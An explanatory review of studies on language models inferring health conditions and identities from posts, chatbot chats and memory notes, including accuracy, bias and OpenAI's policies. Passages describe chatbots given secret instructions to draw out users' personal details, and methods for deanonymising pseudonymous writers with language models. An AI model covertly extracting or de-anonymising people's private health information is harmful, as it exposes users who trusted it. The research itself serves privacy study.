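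Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap on posts that people had labelled for eight emotions, such as hopelessness and loneliness. The best of nine open models, Gemma 3 27B, had an F1 score of 0.75 without training examples, compared with 0.80 for the best fine-tuned model from earlier research. Recognising hopelessness in a post is easier than finding out whether its author is ill, so this is better evidence of how well models read emotions than of how well they infer health.

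Comparisons across studies don't settle whether embeddings are more accurate than word counts either. Fisher and colleagues found an average accuracy of 86% for models that counted words in psychological categories, 84% for older embeddings and 81% for features from transformers. But the 86% came from only five studies, and the kind of text was the only factor that reliably predicted accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found a large advantage for embeddings, but four of their five embedding models used transcribed speech and clinicians' diagnoses, while most of the word-based models used written text and questionnaires. The advantage may therefore have little to do with embeddings.

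On present evidence, a language model without training examples performs about as well as a trained classifier when people talk about their feelings, as it did on the doctor's-visit transcripts described earlier. It is still unclear whether this holds for the most ordinary text. None of these comparisons used ordinary posts together with medical records, as the hospital studies of Facebook did. Ding and colleagues didn't test a trained classifier on the Instagram messages, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't test a language model on the ChatGPT histories.

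### Would stronger models do better?

The published figures may understate what current models can infer, because models stronger than any used in these studies are now available. The studies of memories and unfinished sentences mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Ringwald and colleagues used GPT-5, which was the most accurate of their six models, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.5.

Progress on this task has been uneven, however. On the memories, the AUC rose from 0.66 for GPT-3.5 to 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4.5, but o1-pro, a model designed to reason at length before answering, reached only 0.73. On the patients' unfinished sentences, GPT-3.5 did as well as GPT-4o.

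Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's result from 0.73 to 0.85, which shows that the memories contained more usable information than the model had extracted before. A future model might extract some of that information without fine-tuning. But some of the improvement may reflect facts about this group of people that would be unavailable to any general model, such as how often people of a certain age report a high score.

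### Acting only on confident predictions

Someone can exploit these predictions even if some are wrong, by acting only on the ones the model is most certain about, if its output indicates which those are.

Moon and colleagues' fine-tuned model assigns a probability to each possible PHQ-9 score from 0 to 27. The probabilities above a cut-off add up to the chance of depression, and the gap between that and the chance of no depression serves as a confidence score. With a low cut-off of 5, the model classified 73% of test participants correctly. Among the 11.5% with a confidence score above 0.95, it was right 93% of the time, and the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. The 93% doesn't show how many of the confident predictions were of depression, so it isn't a positive predictive value.

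The model's performance got worse as its stated confidence rose. This matters for people using an ordinary chatbot, who may see only the written answer and not the probabilities behind it. If a chatbot says it is 95% sure that a writer is depressed, that answer may be no more reliable than one it describes as a guess.

### How noisy questionnaires limit measured accuracy

Most of these studies treat questionnaire answers as the truth, but people sometimes fill in questionnaires carelessly, misunderstand questions or hide symptoms. When this makes an answer wrong, researchers count a correct inference about the person's health as an error.

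Tieleman and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversations and questionnaire answers of 750 users and asked it to look for contradictions, such as a user who reported no trouble sleeping and then described a sleep problem to the chatbot. It flagged contradictions between the conversation and the total score for 10% of users, and for 33% of those with minimal scores. A quarter of the users with minimal scores had answered zero to every question. Some may really have had no symptoms, but others may have clicked through without reading. The audit has its own errors because a language model decided what counted as a contradiction.

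Such noise puts a limit on the correlation that any model can reach. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The highest possible correlation between a perfect measure of depression and the questionnaire is the square root of that reliability:

maximum correlation = √reliability

With a reliability of 0.8, the limit is 0.89.

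The effect on the AUC can be much larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 people have depression, and that a questionnaire correctly classifies 85% of them and 90% of everyone else. It labels 175 people as depressed, but only 85 of them are. A model that classified all 1,000 people correctly would agree with the questionnaire on 85 of the 175 people labelled as depressed and on 810 of the other 825. Its AUC against the questionnaire would be only 0.73.

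An AUC of 0.75 against a questionnaire could therefore understate how well a model detects the illness itself. It could also overstate it, because someone who plays down their symptoms on a questionnaire may do the same in a diary, and the model's prediction would then match a wrong questionnaire result. A model fine-tuned on questionnaire scores can also learn who tends to give high answers, which raises its measured accuracy without making it better at detecting depression.

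Using clinicians' diagnoses should reduce the problem, and the models reviewed by Zhang and colleagues did match diagnoses better than they matched questionnaires. But seven of the eight models tested against diagnoses used transcribed speech, often from clinical interviews, while all seven tested against questionnaires used written text. We can't tell from these studies how much of the difference came from better ground truth and how much from more revealing text. The diary study helps a little, because its correlation for negative affectivity was about the same against interviews as against people's own reports.

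### Conditions other than depression

Suicide risk was about as easy to infer as depression in Lho and colleagues' study of psychiatric patients. Of the 882 patients with scores on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, 47% counted as high risk. The language models had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 when given no examples, and the best trained classifier had 0.74. These patients were already in psychiatric care and were answering prompts about how they saw themselves, so the figures don't measure how well a model could infer suicide risk from their ordinary messages.

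The diary results provide limited evidence on anxiety, because the correlation of 0.60 combines anxiety disorders with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. For harmful use of alcohol and drugs, the closest result is a correlation of 0.18, which was too small to distinguish from chance. But the models had rated impulsiveness, not substance use. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to explain its ratings, it treated drinking alone when feeling low as a sign of negative emotion instead of impulsiveness. Asking the models directly about drinking might have produced a better result.

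None of these studies tested physical conditions such as pregnancy and diabetes, which footprint models predicted from Facebook posts with the highest AUCs in the hospital study. A language model might do well on pregnancy, since it could connect a sudden dislike of coffee, a refused glass of wine and a question about sushi without any training cases. It might do much worse on diabetes if the useful signs are as indirect as religious language. Both are guesses that need to be tested by comparing a model's answers with medical records.

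## What can be inferred from conversations with a chatbot?

A language model can often infer things a person never stated from a conversation about their mental health. However, the most detailed measurements come from invented patients and may not hold for real users. Real users also tell chatbots a lot about their health directly, and a chatbot with a memory can carry what it learns or guesses into later conversations.

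### Invented patients with known answers

To check an inference about someone's health, researchers need to know the person's actual condition, and few people would share both their private conversations and their medical history. Wang and colleagues therefore made up the mental health conversations they studied. They took 240 profiles from a large US government health survey, 80 each for people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Each profile listed 21 attributes, nine about health and support and the rest about matters such as age, job and marital status.

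Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in each profile. The researchers told it to write casually, keep personal information private by default and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot without access to the profile. Claude averaged about 12 messages per conversation. GPT-5.4 then read the transcript and listed up to three ranked guesses for each attribute it found evidence about.

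The model guessed nine attributes per conversation on average, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. It therefore identified about seven of the 21 attributes in a profile, or 33%. If an attribute counts as correct when any of the model's three guesses was right, accuracy rises to 94.3% and the share of the profile to 41%. By that measure, the model inferred 15 attributes from the most revealing conversation. They described a 43-year-old married mother with a master's degree who worked in a hospital and had depression and an anxiety disorder.

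Two other results sound more alarming, but they also allow three guesses per attribute. GPT-5.4 correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45%. One of the six is the three-level distress scale mentioned earlier, so a program that guessed "low", "moderate" and "serious" for everyone would have scored 240 out of 240 on the first measure without using the conversations at all. Two more are yes-or-no questions about counselling, where two guesses cover every possible answer.

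First guesses are more informative. GPT-5.4 chose the right distress level 65% of the time. The three levels were equally common, so always choosing the same one would be right about 33% of the time. The model therefore used some information about distress in the text. Its 89% accuracy on whether the person was in counselling is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often the most common answer was correct.

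Even the 65% partly reflects the study's design. The researchers gave Claude a profile stating how distressed its character was and instructed it to let that level shape the character's mood, so GPT-5.4 was inferring something Claude had been told to express. They also told every patient, including those with low distress, that they were going through a difficult period. This may explain why GPT-5.4 recovered nearly the same share of the profile in all three groups, which Wang and colleagues interpret as evidence that all users face a similar risk.

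To check whether the conversations were realistic, the researchers ran the same model on transcripts of real counselling sessions. It made guesses about an average of 9.1 attributes per session, almost the same as for the invented patients, but only because large differences cancelled out.

| Attribute | Guess made, invented patients | Guess made, real counselling | First guess right, invented patients |
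| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% | 95% |
| Level of distress | 96% | 48% | 65% |
| Level of depression | 86% | 27% | 73% |
| How often depressed | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Age | 47% | 88% | 87% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% | 100% |

The invented patients revealed much more about their mental health than real ones did, and much less about who they were. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore probably overestimates the exposure of mental health attributes. The overestimate could be large. GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the level of depression in about 63% of the invented conversations, but the figure would be 20% if it had made guesses as rarely as it did for real counselling, with the same accuracy.

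The invented patients also used words such as "hopeless" and "never" more than real patients did, used "I" slightly less, and showed far less variation in emotion from one message to the next. Their distress was probably easier to spot than a real person's, which is a problem for any test that relies on synthetic text. Real counselling is also an imperfect comparison, since people may tell a therapist things they wouldn't type into a chatbot. The transcripts came without profiles, so nobody knows how many of the model's guesses about real patients were right.

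The study provides almost no evidence about physical health. GPT-5.4 guessed at a physical condition in one conversation and at medication in 12, and it never guessed whether anyone was pregnant. Tieleman and colleagues' study of people using the chatbot Ash provides better evidence about mental health, because the people and their questionnaire answers were real.

### What people tell ChatGPT about their health

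In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who had downloaded their whole chat histories and donated them for research. They used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label any health information in the users' messages.

It found personal health information in about 21% of conversations, but this category is broad. In roughly 40% of these cases, the main item was the user's age, sex or job, given as background to a health question. In another 25%, it was diet, exercise, sleep or supplements. Symptoms were the main item in 16% of these cases, and stigmatised conditions, which included mental illness, HIV and drug use, in 8%. So about 5% of all conversations were mainly about symptoms or a stigmatised condition, which is still about nine conversations for the average participant.

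Some of those symptoms probably belonged to other people. The researchers instructed the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. A nursing student asking about chest pain would count as a patient, and so would a father who asked how to bring down a fever without saying it was his daughter's. Zaman and Hoque checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them, which shows that the model followed the instructions but doesn't confirm that the users had the symptoms.

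People ask chatbots about health for many reasons, and the text of a question often doesn't reveal whose health it concerns. If a company analyses its users' chats with a program that assumes they are asking about their own health, its inferences will sometimes be wrong even when everything the users wrote was true.

The participants may not be typical of their countries, since all of them knew how to export their data and more than three-quarters were under 35. The model found some health information in about a third of conversations from Brazil, compared with less than a fifth of those from each of the other three countries.

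### Drawing people out

A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, whereas a forum post is finished before anyone reads it. Researchers have varied chatbots' manner and compared what people reveal to them. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which people, including those who were otherwise careful about privacy, disclosed more to chatbots that seemed human or empathetic, or that first shared something about themselves. One of the papers they cite, by Zhan and colleagues (2025), concerns chatbots that researchers designed to extract personal information.

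These experiments measured what people disclosed but did not test what a model inferred from it. Still, each extra detail gives a model more evidence for an inference, and a seemingly harmless question, such as how someone has been sleeping, can draw out details that suggest an illness.

A chatbot can have this effect without anyone intending it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 18 Americans who regularly used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support described how the habit began. Most had started with practical tasks, such as drafting emails or organising work, and gradually moved on to discussing relationships, distress and sometimes self-diagnosis. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". Others had given up therapy because of the cost, or didn't want to burden their friends.

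Vecchione and colleagues argue that several design features encouraged the shift, including human-like cues, a tendency to agree with the user and the lack of a natural stopping point. Interviews can't establish that these features caused it. The researchers also recruited only people who already used chatbots for support, so the study doesn't show how common the shift is. But it does show why a user's first decision to trust a chatbot may be a poor guide to what their conversations later reveal. For example, someone who was comfortable sharing work emails may never have decided to share information about their health.

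### From a guess to a record

Until recently, ChatGPT's memory consisted mainly of short notes about the user, which the model wrote during conversations and could use in later ones. Two research teams obtained these notes from people who had exported their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 notes from 65 users, most of them in Europe and the United States. Zaman and Hoque analysed 7,051 notes from 766 of their participants.

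Both teams found that ChatGPT saved nearly all the notes without an explicit request. Only 4% of the notes in one study and 5% in the other followed a message with a phrase such as "remember this". Zaman and Hoque say this contradicts OpenAI's statement that users control what ChatGPT remembers, but Dash and colleagues point out that the same OpenAI page said ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

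OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the notes ChatGPT had saved about 35% of participants.

It's less certain how many of the notes concern health. Dash and colleagues' results imply about 4% or 5%. Zaman and Hoque report 41%, but that figure is doubtful because the model they used also scored each note for privacy risk and gave 82% of notes the lowest score, which was for text with no personal health information. By that measure, at most 18% of the notes contained any. Both studies used language models to label the notes, and when Dash and colleagues checked their model's labels, it agreed with human readers only 73% of the time on which notes contained personal or sensitive data.

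Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory records passing symptoms as lasting traits. One of their examples, with details changed to protect the user, is the note "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". The note has no date, so a model that reads it a year later could reasonably assume the user is still ill.

ChatGPT does save notes about users' symptoms, but it doesn't seem to do so often. Symptoms were the main item in 16% of the conversations with health information (about 6,100 conversations), but in only 4% of the notes with such information (125 notes). This comparison is rough because some users had turned memory off and some conversations may predate the feature. Dash and colleagues found that the notes recorded people's wishes and intentions far more often than their emotions, which suggests that ChatGPT favoured details likely to stay true.

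Most notes repeated what the user had said. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each note with the user's messages, and it classified 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from files that GPT-4o had no access to.

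The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said, is weaker evidence because common words will appear in almost any long history. The figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history.

A guess about Nirvana does little harm, but a guess about someone's health could matter a lot. Suppose someone asks for low-sugar breakfasts. A model might guess that the user has diabetes and suggest porridge, and the guess would end with the conversation. But if the model saves the note "User has diabetes", it will treat the diagnosis as a fact in later conversations, although the user may have been cooking for a relative. The model might then save further notes based on the first one. Anyone who gains access to the account, such as a partner who shares the computer, can read the notes.

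One advantage of a written note over a silent inference is that the user can find and delete it, but this has become harder. According to Zaman and Hoque, OpenAI had by September 2026 made a general summary the default. Users can't see the individual notes in this summary, although they can switch back to the older system. The data export no longer seems to include the notes either, so researchers may be unable to repeat these studies on the new system. Zaman and Hoque found no comparable field in the exports from Claude or Gemini, so they couldn't compare those chatbots' memories with ChatGPT's.

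Dash and colleagues also trained language models to help keep such facts out of memory by rephrasing questions so that they no longer refer to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a small test on about 36 questions, the researchers judged that nearly all the rephrased questions revealed less about the user and that around nine in ten still produced a useful answer.

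This removes the disclosure but leaves a clue, since most people who ask how to quit cannabis presumably either use it or know someone who does. Under the rule in Zaman and Hoque's study, the model would probably still have attributed the habit to the user.

### What OpenAI infers from conversations

OpenAI already looks for signs of mental illness in its users' conversations, mainly for safety. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show such signs:

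| Sign | Share of weekly users |
| --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

0.15% of 100 million users is 150,000 people. The figure for suicidal planning covers explicit signs, so it includes people who stated their intentions. The estimate for psychosis and mania probably relies more on inference, because few people in a psychotic episode would describe themselves that way.

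These are estimates for a population, and they don't mean that OpenAI can reliably identify the individuals. The company itself compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. At a base rate of 0.15%, 12% of the people it flags would be at risk. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the share would rise to 57%. (The error rates are invented, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the real ones.)

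A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a gentler reply and a helpline number, but it could do more if the system keeps a record. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes in which a model records earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time, which it doesn't specify, and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

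A good reason to keep the notes is that a question about medication doses may look harmless without a record that the same person spoke of suicide the day before. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, but the average doesn't show how many or how serious they were.

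OpenAI also infers users' ages. According to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. If the system wrongly classifies an adult as under 18, it restricts some content until the adult proves their age to an outside company with a live selfie or an identity document. A wrong inference can therefore lead someone to disclose additional personal information. OpenAI concedes that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate on that page.

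Advertising gives a company a reason to use what it infers about its users. When ChatGPT began showing ads to some American users in February 2026, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) not to show them near health and mental health topics. By April, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, OpenAI no longer blocked ads near medical advice by default.

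The current rule in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) is narrower than the original promise. It bars ads from conversations that involve a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and from those that involve significant mental distress. A passing mention of illness doesn't necessarily block an ad. OpenAI may also approve some health advertisers in the US, including health insurers, hospitals and companies that sell medical tests.

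To apply this privacy rule, OpenAI's software has to infer whether a conversation involves someone's sensitive health condition. The rule is most likely to fail when the user describes symptoms without naming an illness, but there is little public evidence on how often it does. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, found ads on 29% of the healthcare prompts it tried in July 2026. These were commercial queries rather than personal conversations, so the result doesn't show that the rule fails.

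The rule also governs only where an ad appears, not what information the system uses to choose it. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, another help page, says that personalised ads can draw on past chats and memory if the user has those settings on. The page doesn't make clear whether the system ignores health details in them. Someone might discuss their diabetes on Monday and see no ads, then ask for snack ideas on Tuesday and see an ad chosen partly because of Monday's conversation.

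OpenAI tells users that advertisers never receive their chats, memories or health information, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But advertisers can suggest which conversations suit their ads, so an advertiser that asks for conversations about low-sugar cooking can guess why someone who clicked its ad was interested.

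## Where does the comparison with footprint models fail?

Research on footprint models is a poor guide to which health conditions a language model can infer and how it infers them. A footprint model adds up weak signs it learned from people with known diagnoses, whereas a language model can connect a single detail to a condition nobody trained it to predict. A language model can also help someone work out who wrote the text. For evaluating language models, the footprint research is useful mainly for its advice on measuring errors.

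### One post, two models

Suppose someone writes this on a forum under a pseudonym:

> "Off to Leeds on Friday for the bell-ringing weekend. Does anyone know if the fridges in the hotel rooms stay on when you take your key card out? Mine went off last year and I lost the lot. Also, is there a shop near the station that sells those little juice cartons? I like to have one in my coat pocket."

A footprint model for diabetes would convert these 61 words into word shares and topic scores. The post would count slightly towards topics such as travel and shopping, but those scores would not capture why the fridge matters. The Facebook model described earlier learned about diabetes from only 49 patients. Few of them, if any, would have written about hotel fridges, so the algorithm would have had no statistical basis for keeping the word. If 1% of the forum's users take insulin, such a model might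 estimate this writer's chance of taking it at 1.1%.

A language model can use two facts about the world. People keep spare insulin in a fridge, and many who take it carry something sugary in case their blood sugar drops. Neither clue is conclusive, but together they are strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who take insulin are 20 times as likely as others to ask such a question about the fridge, and 15 times as likely to want juice in a coat pocket. If the two clues are independent, their ratios multiply the starting odds:

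1:99 × 20 × 15 = 300:99, or about 75%

The fridge alone would give a probability of 17%. A language model may not do this calculation, but the calculation shows how confident a guess based on the clues should be. There is still a one-in-four chance that the guess is wrong, since the writer might, for example, be travelling with a diabetic husband.

### An open list of conditions

Training a footprint model requires labelled patients for each condition, so the hospital study of 999 people could not have covered a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone with a language model can ask about that disease, or ask without naming a condition.

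In their test of AI assistants, Huang and colleagues gave a second model the assistants' messages and asked for open-ended guesses, with no list of conditions to choose from. The clues were small. A request for low-sodium food suggested high blood pressure, and one for blackout curtains and a room away from the elevators suggested insomnia.

A test that covers only depression is therefore incomplete. A model could be bad at inferring depression, where few single details are conclusive, but good at inferring coeliac disease, where a question about gluten-free communion wafers might be enough. Testing every condition is impossible, so a test has to use a sample that includes some rare ones.

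### A few near-certain cases

When a model relies on telling details, its average accuracy can fail to show the risk to the people who are most exposed. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people have a condition. Ten of those 100 mention a telling detail, as does one of the other 900. A model that flags only those 11 people is right about ten of them, a positive predictive value of 91%. But it misses the other 90 people with the condition, so its AUC is only 0.55, lower than that of the Facebook model that barely predicted psychoses.

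A model that adds up weak signs has the opposite profile. Under the equal-variance normal model, and with a base rate of 10%, the odds that a person has depression are:

odds = (1/9) × e^(dx − d²/2)

Here x is the person's score, in standard deviations above the average for people without depression, and d is 0.70 for an AUC of 0.69, as before. A 90% chance of depression means odds of 9, which requires x = 6.6. Fewer than one depressed person in 100 million would score that high. Real scores may not follow the curve so far out, but a model like this can hardly ever give anyone a 90% chance of depression, even though its AUC is well above 0.55.

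The contrast is only partial, because a footprint model can also be used to identify the predictions most likely to be correct. To make this possible, *I Can Tell Your Secrets* (2025) adjusted a classifier's confidence scores to match its accuracy when inferring private attributes from people's activity inside large phone apps.

The clearest evidence that language models make some near-certain inferences comes from a related task, naming the person behind an anonymised interview. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 interviews that a language model had written from public information about real people. Wen and Li gave other models web search and asked them to name each person. In the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% of the proposed names were right. Among the names that a model had marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

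Part of that gap arises because a model could propose several names for one interview, of which at most one could be correct. A guess about an illness is also harder to check on the web than a name. Still, a privacy test that reports only an average would miss this pattern, so it should also report how many people a model identifies when nearly all of its answers must be right.

If a text contains no telling detail, a chatbot can ask for one. Staab and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4 play a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal any of these. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time overall and 68% of the time for sex, compared with about 50% for random guessing of sex.

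The simulation involved no real people and didn't cover health, so it is weak evidence of what a chatbot could learn about someone's illness. It does show that a chatbot's test results depend partly on which questions it asks and how long the person keeps talking.

### Refusals, confidence and invented reasons

A regression returns a score for any text, but a language model can decline to answer. This complicates scoring because the model may be withholding an answer it has already found. In one of Wen and Li's tests, an instruction to protect privacy cut the share of interviews that models identified correctly from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

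When a model does answer, its stated confidence may mean very little. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three students' handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
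| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the least accurate model was the most confident. For five of the six models, confidence was no higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong, so a confident tone can't replace a measured error rate. The study can't show how often models misjudge age, since it used only three texts, and Lee chose them because they defy expectations.

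This seems to conflict with Wen and Li's results, where confidence was a good guide to accuracy. The difference may lie in the task, since a model can check a name against several facts but has only an impression of style to go on when it guesses an age. Confidence wasn't always reliable in Wen and Li's results either. When Wen and Li took away web search, two models were still right more than 93% of the time when confident, but the share of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" confidence names that were right fell from 99% to 55%. Anyone who wants to use a model's confidence as a filter therefore has to test it on that model and that task.

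The reasons a language model gives are no more dependable. A researcher can read a regression's weights and see what raised a person's score, as with the schizophrenia model that relied on words such as "thanks". A language model's explanation is more generated text, so it can't be read in the same way. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that are plausible to a reader from those that are faithful to what drove the answer, and argues that plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness. On mental health, *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) reports that an earlier benchmark found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble giving faithful reasons for their judgements.

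Lee also told the models the right answers and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4, which had done worst, cited its own stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations.

If a model infers that the writer of the Leeds post has diabetes and lists the fridge and the juice as evidence, the explanation will sound right whether or not those details produced the answer. A better check is to delete both details and ask again. If the answer stays the same, it must have had some other basis.

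### Guessing from stereotypes

A model can also base its guess on a stereotype. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that reveal nothing about the person asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked for that person's sex, race, social status, education and type of location. The right response was to decline. GPT-5 nearly always did, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time.

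For the cruise question, one set of answers described a well-off, educated white woman from a city. The stated reasons were that women plan ahead for holidays and that cruises attract white people with money to spare. Across all the questions, most models defaulted to describing the author as male, white and urban.

Footprint models also use group differences, but they learn them from people whose diagnoses are known, and a demographic baseline shows how much those differences contribute. A language model learns its associations from what people have written, true or false. Some of its guesses will be right only because many people fit the stereotype, so evaluators who don't include a demographic baseline can mistake prejudice for skill at reading clues.

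Dialect can trigger such guesses too. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models the same messages in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. Every model labeled the second version angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average. Footprint models have linked hostile language to depression, so a model that misreads a dialect as anger might also misjudge the writer's health. Törnberg didn't test this, and the anger result comes from only 20 pairs of messages.

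Evidence from diagnosis is more direct. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 descriptions of patients with signs of anorexia. The descriptions in each matched pair differed in only one stated characteristic, such as race or sex. Ten model set-ups diagnosed anorexia almost every time when the symptoms were clear, but when the symptoms were ambiguous, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were about six times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

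Doctors have tended to miss anorexia in men, but the models diagnosed it less often in women. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the errors, because they can't predict it from known human biases.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found mixed evidence of racial bias, including one study in which GPT-4's diagnoses were equally accurate across groups. McCalla and colleagues' results suggest this may be because bias appears mainly when symptoms are ambiguous. The symptoms described in ordinary posts are nearly always ambiguous.

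A model may also form such a picture of someone without stating it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations in which users discussed food, drinks, hobbies and personality. They then applied a simple classifier to the internal states of three open models to identify which group each model associated with the user.

For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the classifier predicted "Asian" for 99% of conversations about stereotypically Asian interests and 7% of conversations about neutral ones. But when the user asked directly, none of the models named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers. These were small models from 2024, and none of the attributes concerned health. Even so, the result suggests that asking a chatbot what it has inferred may not reveal the inference.

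### From a pseudonym to a name

The largest difference is whether the person can be identified. The volunteers who shared their Likes and the patients who shared their Facebook posts had agreed to take part, and the researchers could link each person's Likes or posts to that person's traits. A pseudonymous forum user has some protection from health inference, because a reader who guesses the illness still doesn't know who has it.

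Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much protection a pseudonym gives. To avoid exposing anyone, they studied people who had publicly linked their accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked language models to find the matching account. They also split each Reddit user's history in two and tried to match the halves.

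The table gives recall at 99% precision. Recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of true matches that a method finds, and precision (also called positive predictive value) is the share of proposed matches that are right. The older method adapts one that researchers used in 2008 to identify people from their Netflix ratings.

| Task | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
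| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 10,000 | about 0% | about 33% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

The older method needs data in fixed categories. For the first task, it had to reduce each person to a list of 332 possible attributes, such as cities and employers, so much of the gap arises because it could use less of the text than language models could. The film task is a fairer comparison because both methods worked from the films people discussed. Language models did better on that task but still found very few people.

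Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* with the original Netflix data, which is already in fixed categories. Given four of a person's ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 95% of the time and the older method about 91%. Given only two, GPT-5 found it 79% of the time and the older method 56% to 60%, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method. Language models' main advantage is therefore that they can work with ordinary writing.

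The people in the first task had chosen to link their accounts, so they probably revealed more than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. Wen and Li's real-world results also suggest that tests can overstate how often people would be identified. Their best models named 47% to 48% of the people in the invented interviews, all of whom had public web pages. But Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%) when they searched 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had anonymised.

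Refusals offer limited protection. Two of Wen and Li's five best setups used models that anyone can download and run, so no company can monitor their use. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen's summary of the research for general readers, adds that each step of an attack can look like ordinary work, which makes misuse hard to detect.

### Putting a name to an illness

Ko and colleagues point out that once an anonymous search history is linked to a name, its health searches are linked to that person too. They tested whether a language model could make that link, using search histories that the internet company AOL released without users' names in 2006. They picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests and gave them to a model with web access. The model named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The 40 histories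 were unusually revealing, so this one-in-four rate can't be applied to search users in general.

When someone combines a match with a health inference, both have to be right. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is the product of the two:

chance both are right = precision of the match × positive predictive value of the inference

Suppose a match is right 90% of the time and the inference comes from the Facebook depression model, which has a positive predictive value of 24%. The match and the inference will both be right for only 22% of the people named. For the Leeds post, where the match is 99% likely to be right and the inference 75%, the figure is 74%. If the writer has disclosed a diagnosis, no inference is needed, and the result is about as reliable as the match. Identification therefore adds most to the risk for people who have written openly about their health because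 they trusted a pseudonym.

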